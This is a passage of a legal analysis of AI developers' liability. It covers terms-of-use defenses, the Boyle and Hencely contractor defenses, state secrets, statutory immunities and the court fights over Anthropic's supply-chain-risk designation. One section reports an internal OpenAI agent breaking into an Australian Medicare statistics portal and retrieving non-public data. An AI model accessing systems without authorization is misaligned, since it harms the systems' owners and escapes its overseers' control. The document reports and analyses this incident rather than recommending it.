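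A ban also protects a company less when the company promotes the use it forbids. OpenAI's general terms prohibit using output about a person to make medical decisions about them. But in July 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health, which can connect to users' medical records, for adults across the United States. OpenAI would have trouble convincing a jury that a patient misused ChatGPT by acting on its output about her health. A ban is a stronger defense when a user has worked hard to defeat a safeguard, or when a sophisticated customer has negotiated the ban, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic.

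No court appears to have ruled on the terms-of-use defense in *Raine* as of early December 2026.

### People who never agreed

A contract ordinarily binds only the people who agree to it. The Raines are suing partly in their own right for the loss of their son Adam, and partly on behalf of his estate for what he suffered before he died. OpenAI's terms are more relevant to the estate's claim, which Adam could have brought himself if he had lived. The terms are irrelevant as a contract to someone like Suzanne Adams, who was killed by her son, a ChatGPT user.

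An incident in Australia shows how little terms of use can do when an AI agent harms an outsider. On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it tried and failed to get private data from a government health institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

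OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12 but did not notify Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, until September 10. The company emailed an address meant for tips from the public, and staff did not notice the email until the next day. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized and acknowledged that its models had accessed government websites without authorization "during internal training and evaluation".

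Services Australia had not signed up for the agent, so OpenAI could not rely on a liability cap, an arbitration clause or a promise to check the output. OpenAI also had no outside customer to blame. A product liability claim would be a poor fit because OpenAI had not sold the agent to anyone. To recover the cost of investigating the breach and securing the portal, the agency would probably have to show that OpenAI had been careless.

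Criminal charges would be harder to prove. In *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (Information Age, 2026), Australian lawyer Blaine Hattie said that an agent cannot have intent or knowledge because it is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to prove the fault of the company or person that deployed it. Hattie thinks that will be "very difficult" if nobody foresaw what the agent would do. A negligence claim avoids part of this problem because it depends on what OpenAI should have foreseen, not on what it intended. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said OpenAI could have prevented such attacks by disconnecting the computer from the internet.

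OpenAI's terms would have mattered more if a customer's agent had broken into the portal. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*, another machine-written summary, describes a new section that makes users responsible for what their agents do. Such a clause can help OpenAI recover money from a customer, but the agency could still sue OpenAI, which might have to bear the loss itself if the customer were bankrupt.

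A warning can sometimes affect an outsider's claim even if the outsider never agreed to it. Defamation depends on how a reader understands a statement, so the warnings Riehl saw weakened Walters' case whether or not Walters had agreed to anything. But when an agent breaks into a computer system, the damage doesn't depend on how anyone understands a warning or on what the agent's operator has agreed to.

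### Whether a warning concedes that AI is a product

Some commentators think developers weaken their own defense by relying on warnings. Scott Winters, the Florida pastor suing OpenAI over health advice, alleges that when he asked ChatGPT whether he should go to the hospital with groin tenderness, it replied that the tenderness was very likely not dangerous. Hours later, doctors found large clots in both his lungs. OpenAI responded that, under its terms, users should not rely on ChatGPT as their sole source of medical guidance. Scenarica argues that this response belongs to product liability law, where failure to warn is a standard claim, and that by giving it OpenAI concedes it had a duty to warn.

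A warning doesn't show that the thing it covers is a product, because people give warnings in many settings that have nothing to do with products. A surgeon explains the risks of an operation, and a shopkeeper puts a sign on a wet floor. In *Walters*, OpenAI's warnings helped it in a defamation case that did not require deciding whether ChatGPT was a product. A company can also warn people without admitting that the law requires it to. Law360 reports that OpenAI denies having had a duty to warn in one of the Florida State University cases.

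OpenAI's language in *Raine* is better evidence for the theory, because "misuse" and "unintended use" are standard defenses in product cases. But the Raines sued under product liability law, and OpenAI had to answer their claims. American courts generally let defendants argue in the alternative, so OpenAI can maintain that ChatGPT is not a product and that, if it is one, Adam misused it.

The warnings may also hurt OpenAI as evidence of what it knew. A company that tells every user that its chatbot makes mistakes cannot easily claim that it did not foresee them. A general warning is weaker evidence that the company foresaw a particular injury, such as a blood clot in a man whom ChatGPT had allegedly told to keep resting.

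Winters can also argue that the warning was inadequate. Scenarica points out that a good warning label names the injury and explains what to do instead, and claims that no American court has found a warning as vague as OpenAI's adequate. That claim is too sweeping, because Cason gave weight to similar wording in a defamation case. Still, a patient needs a more specific warning than a journalist with the court file in front of him. If ChatGPT told Winters that his symptom was probably harmless, a jury could find that this reassurance undid any caution he had learned from the terms.

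## Whether government work shields a developer from lawsuits

A developer's contract with the government sometimes affects outsiders who never agreed to it, while its terms of use rarely do. Under the government contractor defense, people hurt by equipment that a contractor built to the military's specifications can lose their case.

### The helicopter in Boyle

In April 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. Its copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but could not get out, and he drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, the Sikorsky division of United Technologies, under Virginia law. He argued, among other things, that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the water pressure. A jury awarded him $725,000, but an appeals court ruled for Sikorsky.

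In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal law could block a design-defect claim against a military contractor, although Congress had passed no statute protecting contractors. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion drew on the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence but not for their "discretionary" decisions. Scalia put the choice of a military design in that category, since it often means trading safety for combat effectiveness. He reasoned that if juries could make a contractor pay for the military's choice, the contractor would either refuse to build the design or raise its price. The government would then pay for a decision that nobody could sue it for directly.

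A supplier has to meet three conditions to use this defense. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have conformed to them, and the supplier must have warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. The first two conditions limit the defense to features an official considered. Without the duty to warn, a supplier could protect a profitable contract by keeping quiet about a danger.

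Scalia gave two examples of purchases that the defense would not normally cover. If an officer orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no particular interest in which way their hatches open. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can provide that capacity and still add a safety feature that state law requires.

In dissent, Justice William Brennan objected that the approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. The majority had also rejected a stricter test, under which a contractor that took a real part in the design would have had to tell the government about safer alternatives. A company can therefore design a feature itself and still use the defense, as long as officials approve it. This matters for AI because developers design their models with little help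 from the military.

### Three versions of a model

In *The Dual-Use AI Boom*, J.D. Koesters and Tyler Lemons, lawyers at the firm Baker Donelson, think each condition is harder to meet for AI than for ordinary equipment. They point out that contracts for AI tend to describe what a system should do, not how it should work, that whether the system conforms to the contract is a matter of probability, and that the developer usually understands the system's failures better than the customer does.

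Suppose an army office buys ordinary chatbot subscriptions, and the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of medicine to a soldier. Because the chatbot is a stock product, the developer cannot show that officials approved the feature that caused the harm. Supplying exactly what the office ordered doesn't help the developer, nor does having warned about wrong medical answers.

A model adapted for classified work is a closer case. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contracts that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed with the Pentagon in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including combat, intelligence and logistics. The contracts show close cooperation, but to use the defense, a developer has to show that officials approved the particular feature at issue.

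Suppose one of these models mistakes an ambulance for a military truck, and soldiers fire on it. If officers had reviewed the alert settings and chosen to flag doubtful vehicles so as to miss fewer real trucks, a victim who blamed the settings would probably lose, because *Boyle* protects that kind of trade-off. The victim might instead argue that the developer had trained the model on too few pictures of ambulances. If no official had reviewed the training data, the developer would have trouble meeting the specification condition.

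An official's signature on the finished system might not shield the developer either. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (5th Cir. 1989), which arose from the deaths of Navy divers in a submarine's diving chamber, the court held that rubber-stamping a contractor's design did not count as approval. Officials who test a model for months and reject several versions have exercised more judgment, but they may still know little about why the model makes mistakes.

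Conformity depends on how the contract describes acceptable performance. If it allows up to 10 errors per 1,000 vehicles, and the model made 120 errors in a test on 20,000 images, or 6 per 1,000, the model conformed even though it was wrong about the ambulance. If the contract also forbade the model ever to mark a vehicle with a red cross as a target, the developer might lose the defense because of the same mistake. Like the air conditioner's cooling capacity, the permitted error rate by itself leaves the developer free to choose how to meet it.

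The Pentagon contracts give developers a chance to satisfy the warning condition. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* quotes provisions for "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which the companies predict dangers from future models. A general forecast might not be enough if the developer's own tests had shown that a particular model confused ambulances with trucks. The condition also covers only dangers the developer knows about, so a company that never ran the test would have nothing to disclose. This is a weakness of the rule, especially for AI, because developers discover many of its faults through testing.

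A developer has its best claim to the defense when the government orders it to remove a safeguard. The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses to rank targets for airstrikes, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). If the Pentagon ordered a version without that refusal, the developer could not both obey the order and keep the safeguard, so a victim would be unlikely to win by arguing that the model should have refused. But the order would not cover a wrong ranking caused by faulty image recognition, or other safeguards that the developer removed on its own initiative. The developer would also have to disclose known side effects of the change, such as the model becoming more likely to help with cyberattacks.

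A vague order would protect the developer less than a precise one. The Intercept obtained a contract document that described OpenAI models for national-security use with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon say the document was a draft and the final contract does not contain the phrase. Even if it did, a court might not find the phrase reasonably precise, because it does not identify which requests the model should accept. A victim could argue that OpenAI had chosen which safeguards to drop.

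### Hencely v. Fluor

For years, some appeals courts gave contractors much broader protection in war zones. The Supreme Court rejected that approach on April 22, 2026, in a case about a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan.

The U.S. military wanted its contractors in Afghanistan to hire as many Afghans as possible. It interviewed Ahmad Nayeb, learned of his past involvement with the Taliban, and approved him anyway. A subcontractor of Fluor, an American company, then hired him to work in a vehicle yard on a military base. Fluor had to supervise him and escort him around the base. On Veterans Day in 2016, Nayeb put on a bomb he had built inside the base and walked toward the site of a five-kilometer race. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, tried to question him, and Nayeb detonated the bomb. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17, including Hencely, who suffered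 permanent brain injuries.

The Army found Fluor primarily responsible. Fluor had let Nayeb check out tools he didn't need for his job, and he used them to make the bomb. On the day of the attack, it failed to notice for nearly an hour that he was missing. Hencely sued under South Carolina law for negligent supervision, among other claims. The trial court ruled for Fluor, and the Fourth Circuit agreed. Under its rule, federal law displaced tort claims over a contractor's part in combat activities under military command, even if the contractor had disobeyed the military.

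In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court set aside that judgment by six votes to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the *Boyle* defense applies when the government has directed the contractor to do what the plaintiff is suing over. The military had required Fluor to hire Afghans, but by Hencely's account it had not told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Fluor could therefore have obeyed both the military and South Carolina's negligence law. The Court returned the case to the lower courts without deciding whether Fluor had been negligent.

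Fluor and the government also argued that the Constitution blocks such suits because it gives the president and Congress the power to wage war. Thomas replied by citing old cases in which American officers had to pay for property they wrongly seized during hostilities. He also cited a 1943 decision that made a dairy obey Pennsylvania's minimum milk prices when it sold to a military base during the Second World War.

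Justice Samuel Alito dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh. Alito thought the suit would require a court to judge military strategy. Fluor planned to blame the Army for letting a former Taliban member onto the base, so its lawyers might ask commanders why they had accepted that risk. Contractors in later wars might hesitate to follow orders for fear of what a jury would think years afterward. A South Carolina court might also have to apply Afghan law.

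### A developer that chose its own design

An AI developer is usually more like the air-conditioner manufacturer than Sikorsky, because it offers the government an existing model. If the government neither required nor authorized the choice that injured someone, *Hencely* gives the developer little basis for immunity, even when the injury happens in a war.

But the ruling does not fully settle what counts as authorization. The Court assumed that Fluor had violated its instructions, whereas an AI developer may have followed all of its instructions. If the contract did not mention a feature, the air-conditioner example favors the victim. If officials knew about the feature and accepted the model anyway, the developer can argue that they authorized it. The law firm Wiley Rein's *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors* (2026) concludes that a contractor's defense under *Boyle* weakens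 as the contractor exercises more discretion.

The distinction between products and services matters here too. Developers prefer to call their systems services in consumer cases, but a developer that relies on *Boyle* would rather say it supplied equipment, because that case concerned a purchase of equipment and courts disagree about whether its defense extends to services. Courts also disagree about whether the defense covers civilian purchases. According to Wiley Rein, three federal appeals courts have applied it to civilian contracts, while the Ninth Circuit has generally limited it to military equipment.

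A developer that operates a model for an agency could invoke the defense from *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction* (1940). A contractor had built dikes on the Missouri River for the government, and the work washed away 95 acres of a family's land. The Supreme Court held that the contractor was not liable for carrying out a project that the government had validly authorized. The defense doesn't cover a contractor that exceeds its authority. In February 2026, the Court held in *GEO Group v. Menocal* that a contractor has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge rejects a *Yearsley* defense. The contractor may have to go through a trial first, which gives plaintiffs more leverage in settlement talks.

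### Combat and state secrets

The lower courts based Fluor's broad immunity on another part of the Federal Tort Claims Act, the combatant-activities exception. It bars suits against the government under the act for claims "arising out of the combatant activities" of the armed forces "during time of war". The exception does not apply directly to contractors. After *Hencely*, the policy behind it can protect a contractor, if at all, only when the conduct that caused the injury was in effect the military's own and state law would conflict with the military's decision.

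If the model in the ambulance example correctly labels the vehicle as civilian and an officer orders the strike anyway, a suit would challenge the officer's decision, so the developer should have a good defense. If the officer instead fires because the model labeled the ambulance a truck, the victim can focus on how the developer built the model. The developer would answer that the officer should have checked, which would bring the military's conduct into the trial, as Alito feared.

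Developers also face claims based on what their military customers do. Koesters and Lemons cite *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology*, a divided 2026 Fourth Circuit ruling that made it possible to sue contractors for conspiracy over their customers' conduct. They suggest that lawyers might use the same theory against suppliers of AI targeting systems.

The state-secrets privilege differs in that it protects information. Courts developed it without a statute, and only the government can claim it. Under *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and then make a formal claim. A judge then decides whether disclosure would pose a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. If the judge accepts the claim, the evidence stays out of the case, no matter how much the plaintiff needs it.

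The state secrets privilege sometimes ends a whole lawsuit. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (9th Cir. 2010), five men sued a flight-planning company for allegedly helping the CIA fly prisoners to countries where interrogators tortured them. The court dismissed the case because the company could not defend itself without risking the exposure of secrets. Someone harmed by a classified targeting model could lose the same way, even if the developer had no contractor defense. In *Hencely*, Justice Alito noted that the government had not ruled out claiming the privilege, though the Supreme Court has called it an "option of last resort".

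### Protection by statute

Congress has created several narrower protections, including the SAFETY Act of 2002, which encourages companies to sell antiterrorism technology. A seller must apply to the Department of Homeland Security, which considers whether the technology works, how much liability the seller faces, and whether the seller would withhold the technology without protection. If the department designates the technology, the seller must carry a set amount of insurance. Its liability for a covered attack cannot exceed that amount, and it does not owe punitive damages. If the technology passes a further review, courts also presume that the government contractor defense applies. A plaintiff can defeat this presumption only by proving fraud or willful misconduct in the seller's application.

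These protections apply when someone deploys the technology against an act that the secretary of homeland security determines to be terrorism. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, MGM Resorts, which owned the hotel he fired from, argued that the law protected it because its security contractor had the department's certification. The secretary had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism, and MGM settled for $800 million before the courts resolved the question. An AI system that screens luggage for bombs might qualify for the law's protection, but selling one would not by itself protect a developer whose chatbot helped a bomber.

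Public Law 85-804, a 1958 statute, lets the government indemnify a contractor, or promise to cover its losses, when this would "facilitate the national defense". The risk must be unusually hazardous or nuclear, the contract must define it, and a senior official, normally the head of the department, must approve the promise. The standard contract clause covers only losses that insurance does not pay, and excludes those caused by senior managers' willful misconduct or bad faith. Suppliers have used such indemnities for work with missile fuel and nuclear-powered ships. Victims can still sue, and an indemnity may help them by ensuring that the contractor can pay. Each indemnity covers only one contract, unlike the Price-Anderson system for nuclear plants.

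The Defense Production Act lets the government require companies to fill its orders before other customers' orders. Under section 707 of the act, a company does not owe damages for anything "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance" with an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. If the Pentagon used the act to take over a developer's computing power, a hospital that lost access to the developer's AI system probably could not sue for breach of contract. It is less clear how far section 707 protects a company from lawsuits by people its product injures. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under such orders asked the government to reimburse what they had paid to settle veterans' claims. The Supreme Court refused, reading section 707 as a defense against liability and leaving its exact scope open.

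Section 707 of the Defense Production Act does not cover voluntary cooperation or orders under other laws. The June 2026 letter that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 relied on export controls, so section 707 would not have protected the company from customer lawsuits over the interruption. In February the Pentagon had threatened to use the act to make Anthropic adapt Claude to military needs, according to Axios, but it designated the company a supply-chain risk instead.

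Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a frontier developer has one of these protections. Biddle reports that many of the Pentagon contracts are heavily redacted, and the redactions could hide an indemnity. In the consumer chatbot suits, the developers have reportedly raised other defenses, such as free speech and misuse.

### Whether strategic importance is enough

Each of these protections depends on something specific, such as an approved design, an official order or a secret document, so a developer does not receive them merely because the country needs its models. Alito's dissent is the best legal argument for a broader rule, and it is stronger for an AI targeting system than for a vehicle yard. Commanders may rely on one model for thousands of decisions, so a trial over its errors could expose how the military chooses targets and which mistakes it tolerates.

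The government has made a version of this argument on behalf of xAI, the developer of Grok. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, filed a lawsuit accusing xAI of illegally running dozens of the gas turbines that power its data center in Mississippi. In June 2026 the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, according to ABC News' *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center* (2026).

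*The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) describes a supporting statement from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley said that Grok had helped American forces use "over 2,000 munitions" on 2,000 targets in the first four days of fighting in Iran. He argued that if the suit shut down the power plant, xAI would lose capacity to improve Grok, and the military would suffer.

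Judge Debra Brown let the government join the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI in October but rejected its claim that it could end the suit by itself (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). The Justice Department then sought a declaration that it has this power (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). The court also denied xAI's motion to dismiss (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). These early trial court rulings under the Clean Air Act do not decide what happens when a model injures someone, but they show that a developer's military value did not automatically stop a private lawsuit.

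Stanley's argument would be hard to limit if courts applied it to injury claims. Any large award against a developer leaves it with less money for military models, but so do taxes and wages. The wartime dairy could have made the same argument, that price rules made it more expensive to feed soldiers. Alito's argument is narrower because it concerns suits that interfere with how the military fights, so even the dissenters' rule would do little to protect OpenAI from a family's suit over their son's use of ChatGPT at home.

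Secrecy is a more serious exception in practice. The more sensitive a developer's work is, the more of the evidence against it may be classified, and some victims will lose for that reason alone. Congress could also protect developers explicitly, as it did for contractors that carried out atomic weapons tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) lists several options, including a statute that would restore broad immunity in combat and one that would protect only contractors following specific orders.

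## How far courts defer to the government on AI developers

Officials who restrict an AI developer on national-security grounds usually ask judges to trust their assessment of the danger. The government withdrew its June 2026 export-control order before any court ruled on it, so the best evidence of how judges respond comes from Anthropic's dispute with the Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War). Two federal courts reviewed that dispute and reached opposite results. The cases are about who may supply the military, and the courts did not decide what Anthropic would owe a person injured by Claude.

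### The contract and the two refusals

Judge Rita Lin set out the history in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after an 18-month review, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

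In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not yet reliable enough to operate weapons on its own, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do with surveillance data. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

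Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that if the company did not accept within three days, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3, Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes.

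### Two statutes and two courts

Both statutes let officials exclude a technology supplier that endangers national security. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it feared that foreign enemies would slip malicious code or counterfeit parts into military computers. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies to more agencies. Their wording overlaps a good deal, but several differences affected Anthropic's cases.

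| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who might cause the harm** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What they might do** | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| **Notice to the supplier** | The statute requires notice to Congress but not advance notice to the supplier | Notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless the matter is urgent |
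| **Where the supplier can sue** | A federal trial court | Only the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days |
| **Ruling on Anthropic** | Unlawful (August 27, 2026) | Lawful, by 2–1 (September 25, 2026) |

Anthropic filed both cases on March 9 because no single court could hear all its claims. Lin had no power to review the designation under section 4713, and the D.C. Circuit was not reviewing the one under section 3252. Both results can also stand because an American company can be "any person" without being "an adversary".

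Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain but do not let it punish Anthropic more widely. Suppose a company writes radar software for the Air Force and booking software for airlines. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the Pentagon can bar the company from using Claude in the radar work. Hegseth's announcement would have made it stop using Claude in the airline work too, and the government conceded to Lin that no statute authorized this.

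### Judge Lin's rulings

On March 26, Lin granted a preliminary injunction blocking the measures while the case continued. She did not order the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon could still switch suppliers by ordinary lawful means. In August, she granted Anthropic summary judgment on most of its claims. Anthropic lost its argument that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers, as well as its claims against agencies that had done nothing or taken only interim steps.

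Lin reviewed the designation under the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires courts to set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary, exceed the agency's authority or skip mandatory procedures. This standard favors the government, and Lin accepted that she also owed it deference on national security. But she required some evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its model.

Michael gave the government's whole rationale in a four-page memorandum that he wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic answered with undisputed evidence that it cannot view, alter or shut down a model once the military is running it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before using it.

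The government then changed its argument. It told Lin that real-time access was not its "true concern" and that Anthropic might instead poison a future version of Claude. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier, as a technology, than any other "black box" model, which left distrust of Anthropic as its only argument. Lin held that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking hard questions or insisting on its terms, and that the statute is aimed at covert attacks, not open disagreements about a contract.

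Lin also thought the government's behavior was inconsistent with its stated fear that Anthropic was a saboteur. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Agencies later worked with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

This is a useful way to review a security decision, because a judge can test whether officials believe their own prediction without making a military prediction herself. But some of the evidence is weaker than Lin suggested. She treated Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act as a sign that he considered Claude essential and therefore not dangerous, but Claude could have been both essential and dangerous. Hegseth wanted to use the act to remove the restrictions he objected to, so the threat is consistent with a fear that Claude would refuse orders. It is harder to reconcile with a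 fear of sabotage, because officials who feared that would not force the supplier to keep serving the military.

The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which less drastic measures he had considered, but the six identical notices he sent to congressional committees did not discuss any.

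### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtained AI during a war. But they agreed to hear the case quickly.

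Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The D.C. Circuit was considering a narrower measure, however, and a company's financial losses will usually look minor beside a risk to troops. If courts always compare the two this way, a developer will rarely get a designation suspended during a war, even if it later wins its case.

At the argument on May 19, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Katsas as saying Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box".

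They formed the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, decided on September 25, 2026. The 2018 act required them to ask much the same questions as Lin had: whether the government's decision was arbitrary, unauthorized, unconstitutional or without substantial support in the record. The formal standard of review therefore does not explain why the courts disagreed.

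Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a risk the statute covers. He cited the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude to stop it from doing things the company opposes, which had more than once stopped it from completing tasks for government users. He also wrote that Anthropic and the Pentagon had recently disagreed about whether the company's terms allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation, "leaving the Department uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed and intended".

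The majority left it to Hegseth, as secretary, to balance the risks of a new technology, and found that he had stayed within the limits of the act and the Constitution. It did not need to find that Anthropic had done or intended anything wrong. This deference is generous, because uncertainty about a model counted in favor of the official who wanted to exclude it.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson joined the other two judges in refusing to suspend the designation in April, but she dissented in September. She disagreed with the majority about the meaning of "supply chain risk". Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explains that she concluded the 2018 act did not authorize the exclusion, and so did not reach the free-speech claim.

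The text solidly supports her conclusion. The definition lists sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction before the phrase "otherwise manipulate". Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things like those before it. If a law punished anyone who stole, vandalized or "otherwise interfered with" a car, few people would apply it to a dealer who openly sold cars only with speed limiters. Anthropic likewise told the Pentagon about its restrictions before the sale.

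The majority's best reply is that Congress changed "adversary" to "any person" and "subvert" to "manipulate", and presumably intended the changes to matter. A commander whose software won't carry out an order is also in the same position whether the supplier acted secretly or openly. But the commander can plan for a disclosed restriction, and the Pentagon can decline to buy the product. Henderson's reading would leave the Pentagon that choice and reserve the statute for suppliers who act underhandedly.

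But declining to buy Claude would not remove it from other contractors' products, as the government argued to Lin. She noted that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned this and that ordinary procurement rules already let agencies deal with some unsuitable subcontractors. The government's point is still the strongest practical reason for using a supply-chain statute, because a model can be embedded several layers down in someone else's software.

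CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, shares Henderson's concern about the statute's reach. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors generally. Any supplier whose product has built-in limits, such as a drone that will not fly near airports, might wonder whether a dispute over those limits could lead to exclusion.

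### Where the reasoning conflicts

The courts disagreed partly because they applied different statutes, but they also drew different conclusions from the same events. Lin discussed a case in which Claude had refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Lin also found that an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in the overseas operation. Nobody at Anthropic tried to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

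Lin thought these incidents showed a supplier that solved problems when they came up, while the D.C. Circuit thought they showed that the military could not be sure what Claude would do. Both descriptions are reasonable. Lin was looking for signs of an enemy and found none, but the D.C. Circuit was looking for signs of unreliability, which are much easier to find in any language model.

Testing reduces that unreliability but cannot remove it. A model might pass 10,000 test prompts and then refuse to rank targets in a situation the testers never tried. Lin relied on the Pentagon's tests mainly to answer the fear of sabotage, so she did not fully address the risk of an unexpected refusal. But that risk applies equally to Anthropic's competitors, which is a problem for the majority. Other developers had accepted "all lawful uses", which gives the Pentagon a right to complain if a model refuses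 but does not make the model more predictable.

The courts disagreed most directly about free speech. A company claiming government retaliation must show that it engaged in protected speech, that it suffered serious harm, and that the speech caused the government's action. Both courts accepted the first two points. Katsas rejected the third because the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic the $200 million agreement even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. Hegseth acted only after Anthropic refused the contract term. In the passage Reason reproduces, Katsas described Hegseth's attack on the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" as pungent, but concluded that "the nub of this dispute was contractual".

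Lin read the same dates differently, concluding that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. Anthropic's two restrictions had been in place for two years without raising concerns among the Pentagon's security staff. Officials first spoke of a supply-chain risk after the dispute reached the newspapers, and Michael complained in his memorandum of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

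Amodei refused the contract and criticized the Pentagon's position in the same public statement, so the timeline alone cannot show which of the two Hegseth was responding to. A judge has to imagine what Hegseth would have done if Amodei had refused privately. Once Anthropic had shown that speech was a substantial motive, Lin put the burden of answering that question on the government. The government failed partly because it said it would have feared secret changes to Claude whatever Anthropic signed, which made it hard to argue that the refusal to sign was the real cause. Anthropic lost in the D.C. Circuit because the majority saw no causal connection between its speech and the government's actions.

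The scope of each case also affected the rulings. Lin reviewed an order to every federal agency and a ban on unrelated private business, neither of which is a normal response to a disagreement over contract terms. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's decision about its own suppliers, which is easier to explain without assuming a wish to punish. A later court could therefore accept both rulings on speech, but it would have to choose between their accounts of Hegseth's motives.

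The third conflict is about fair procedure. The D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had satisfied due process by promptly telling Anthropic of the exclusion and its reasons, then letting the company contest them. Lin held that Anthropic should have had that chance beforehand because the matter was not urgent. The Pentagon had given itself six months to phase out Claude. Lin relied on *Hesai*, an August ruling in which the D.C. Circuit faulted the government for labeling a company a "Chinese military company" without proper advance notice.

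A hearing before the designation might have mattered. The main danger in Michael's memorandum was that Anthropic could switch off a deployed model, and Anthropic could have explained that it had no way to do so. Deference makes most sense when officials know more than judges, but Anthropic knew more than the officials about what it could do to a deployed model.

Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic, while the only outside brief for the government came from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. But courts defer to the officials in charge regardless of which side has more experts.

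### Rehearing and appeals

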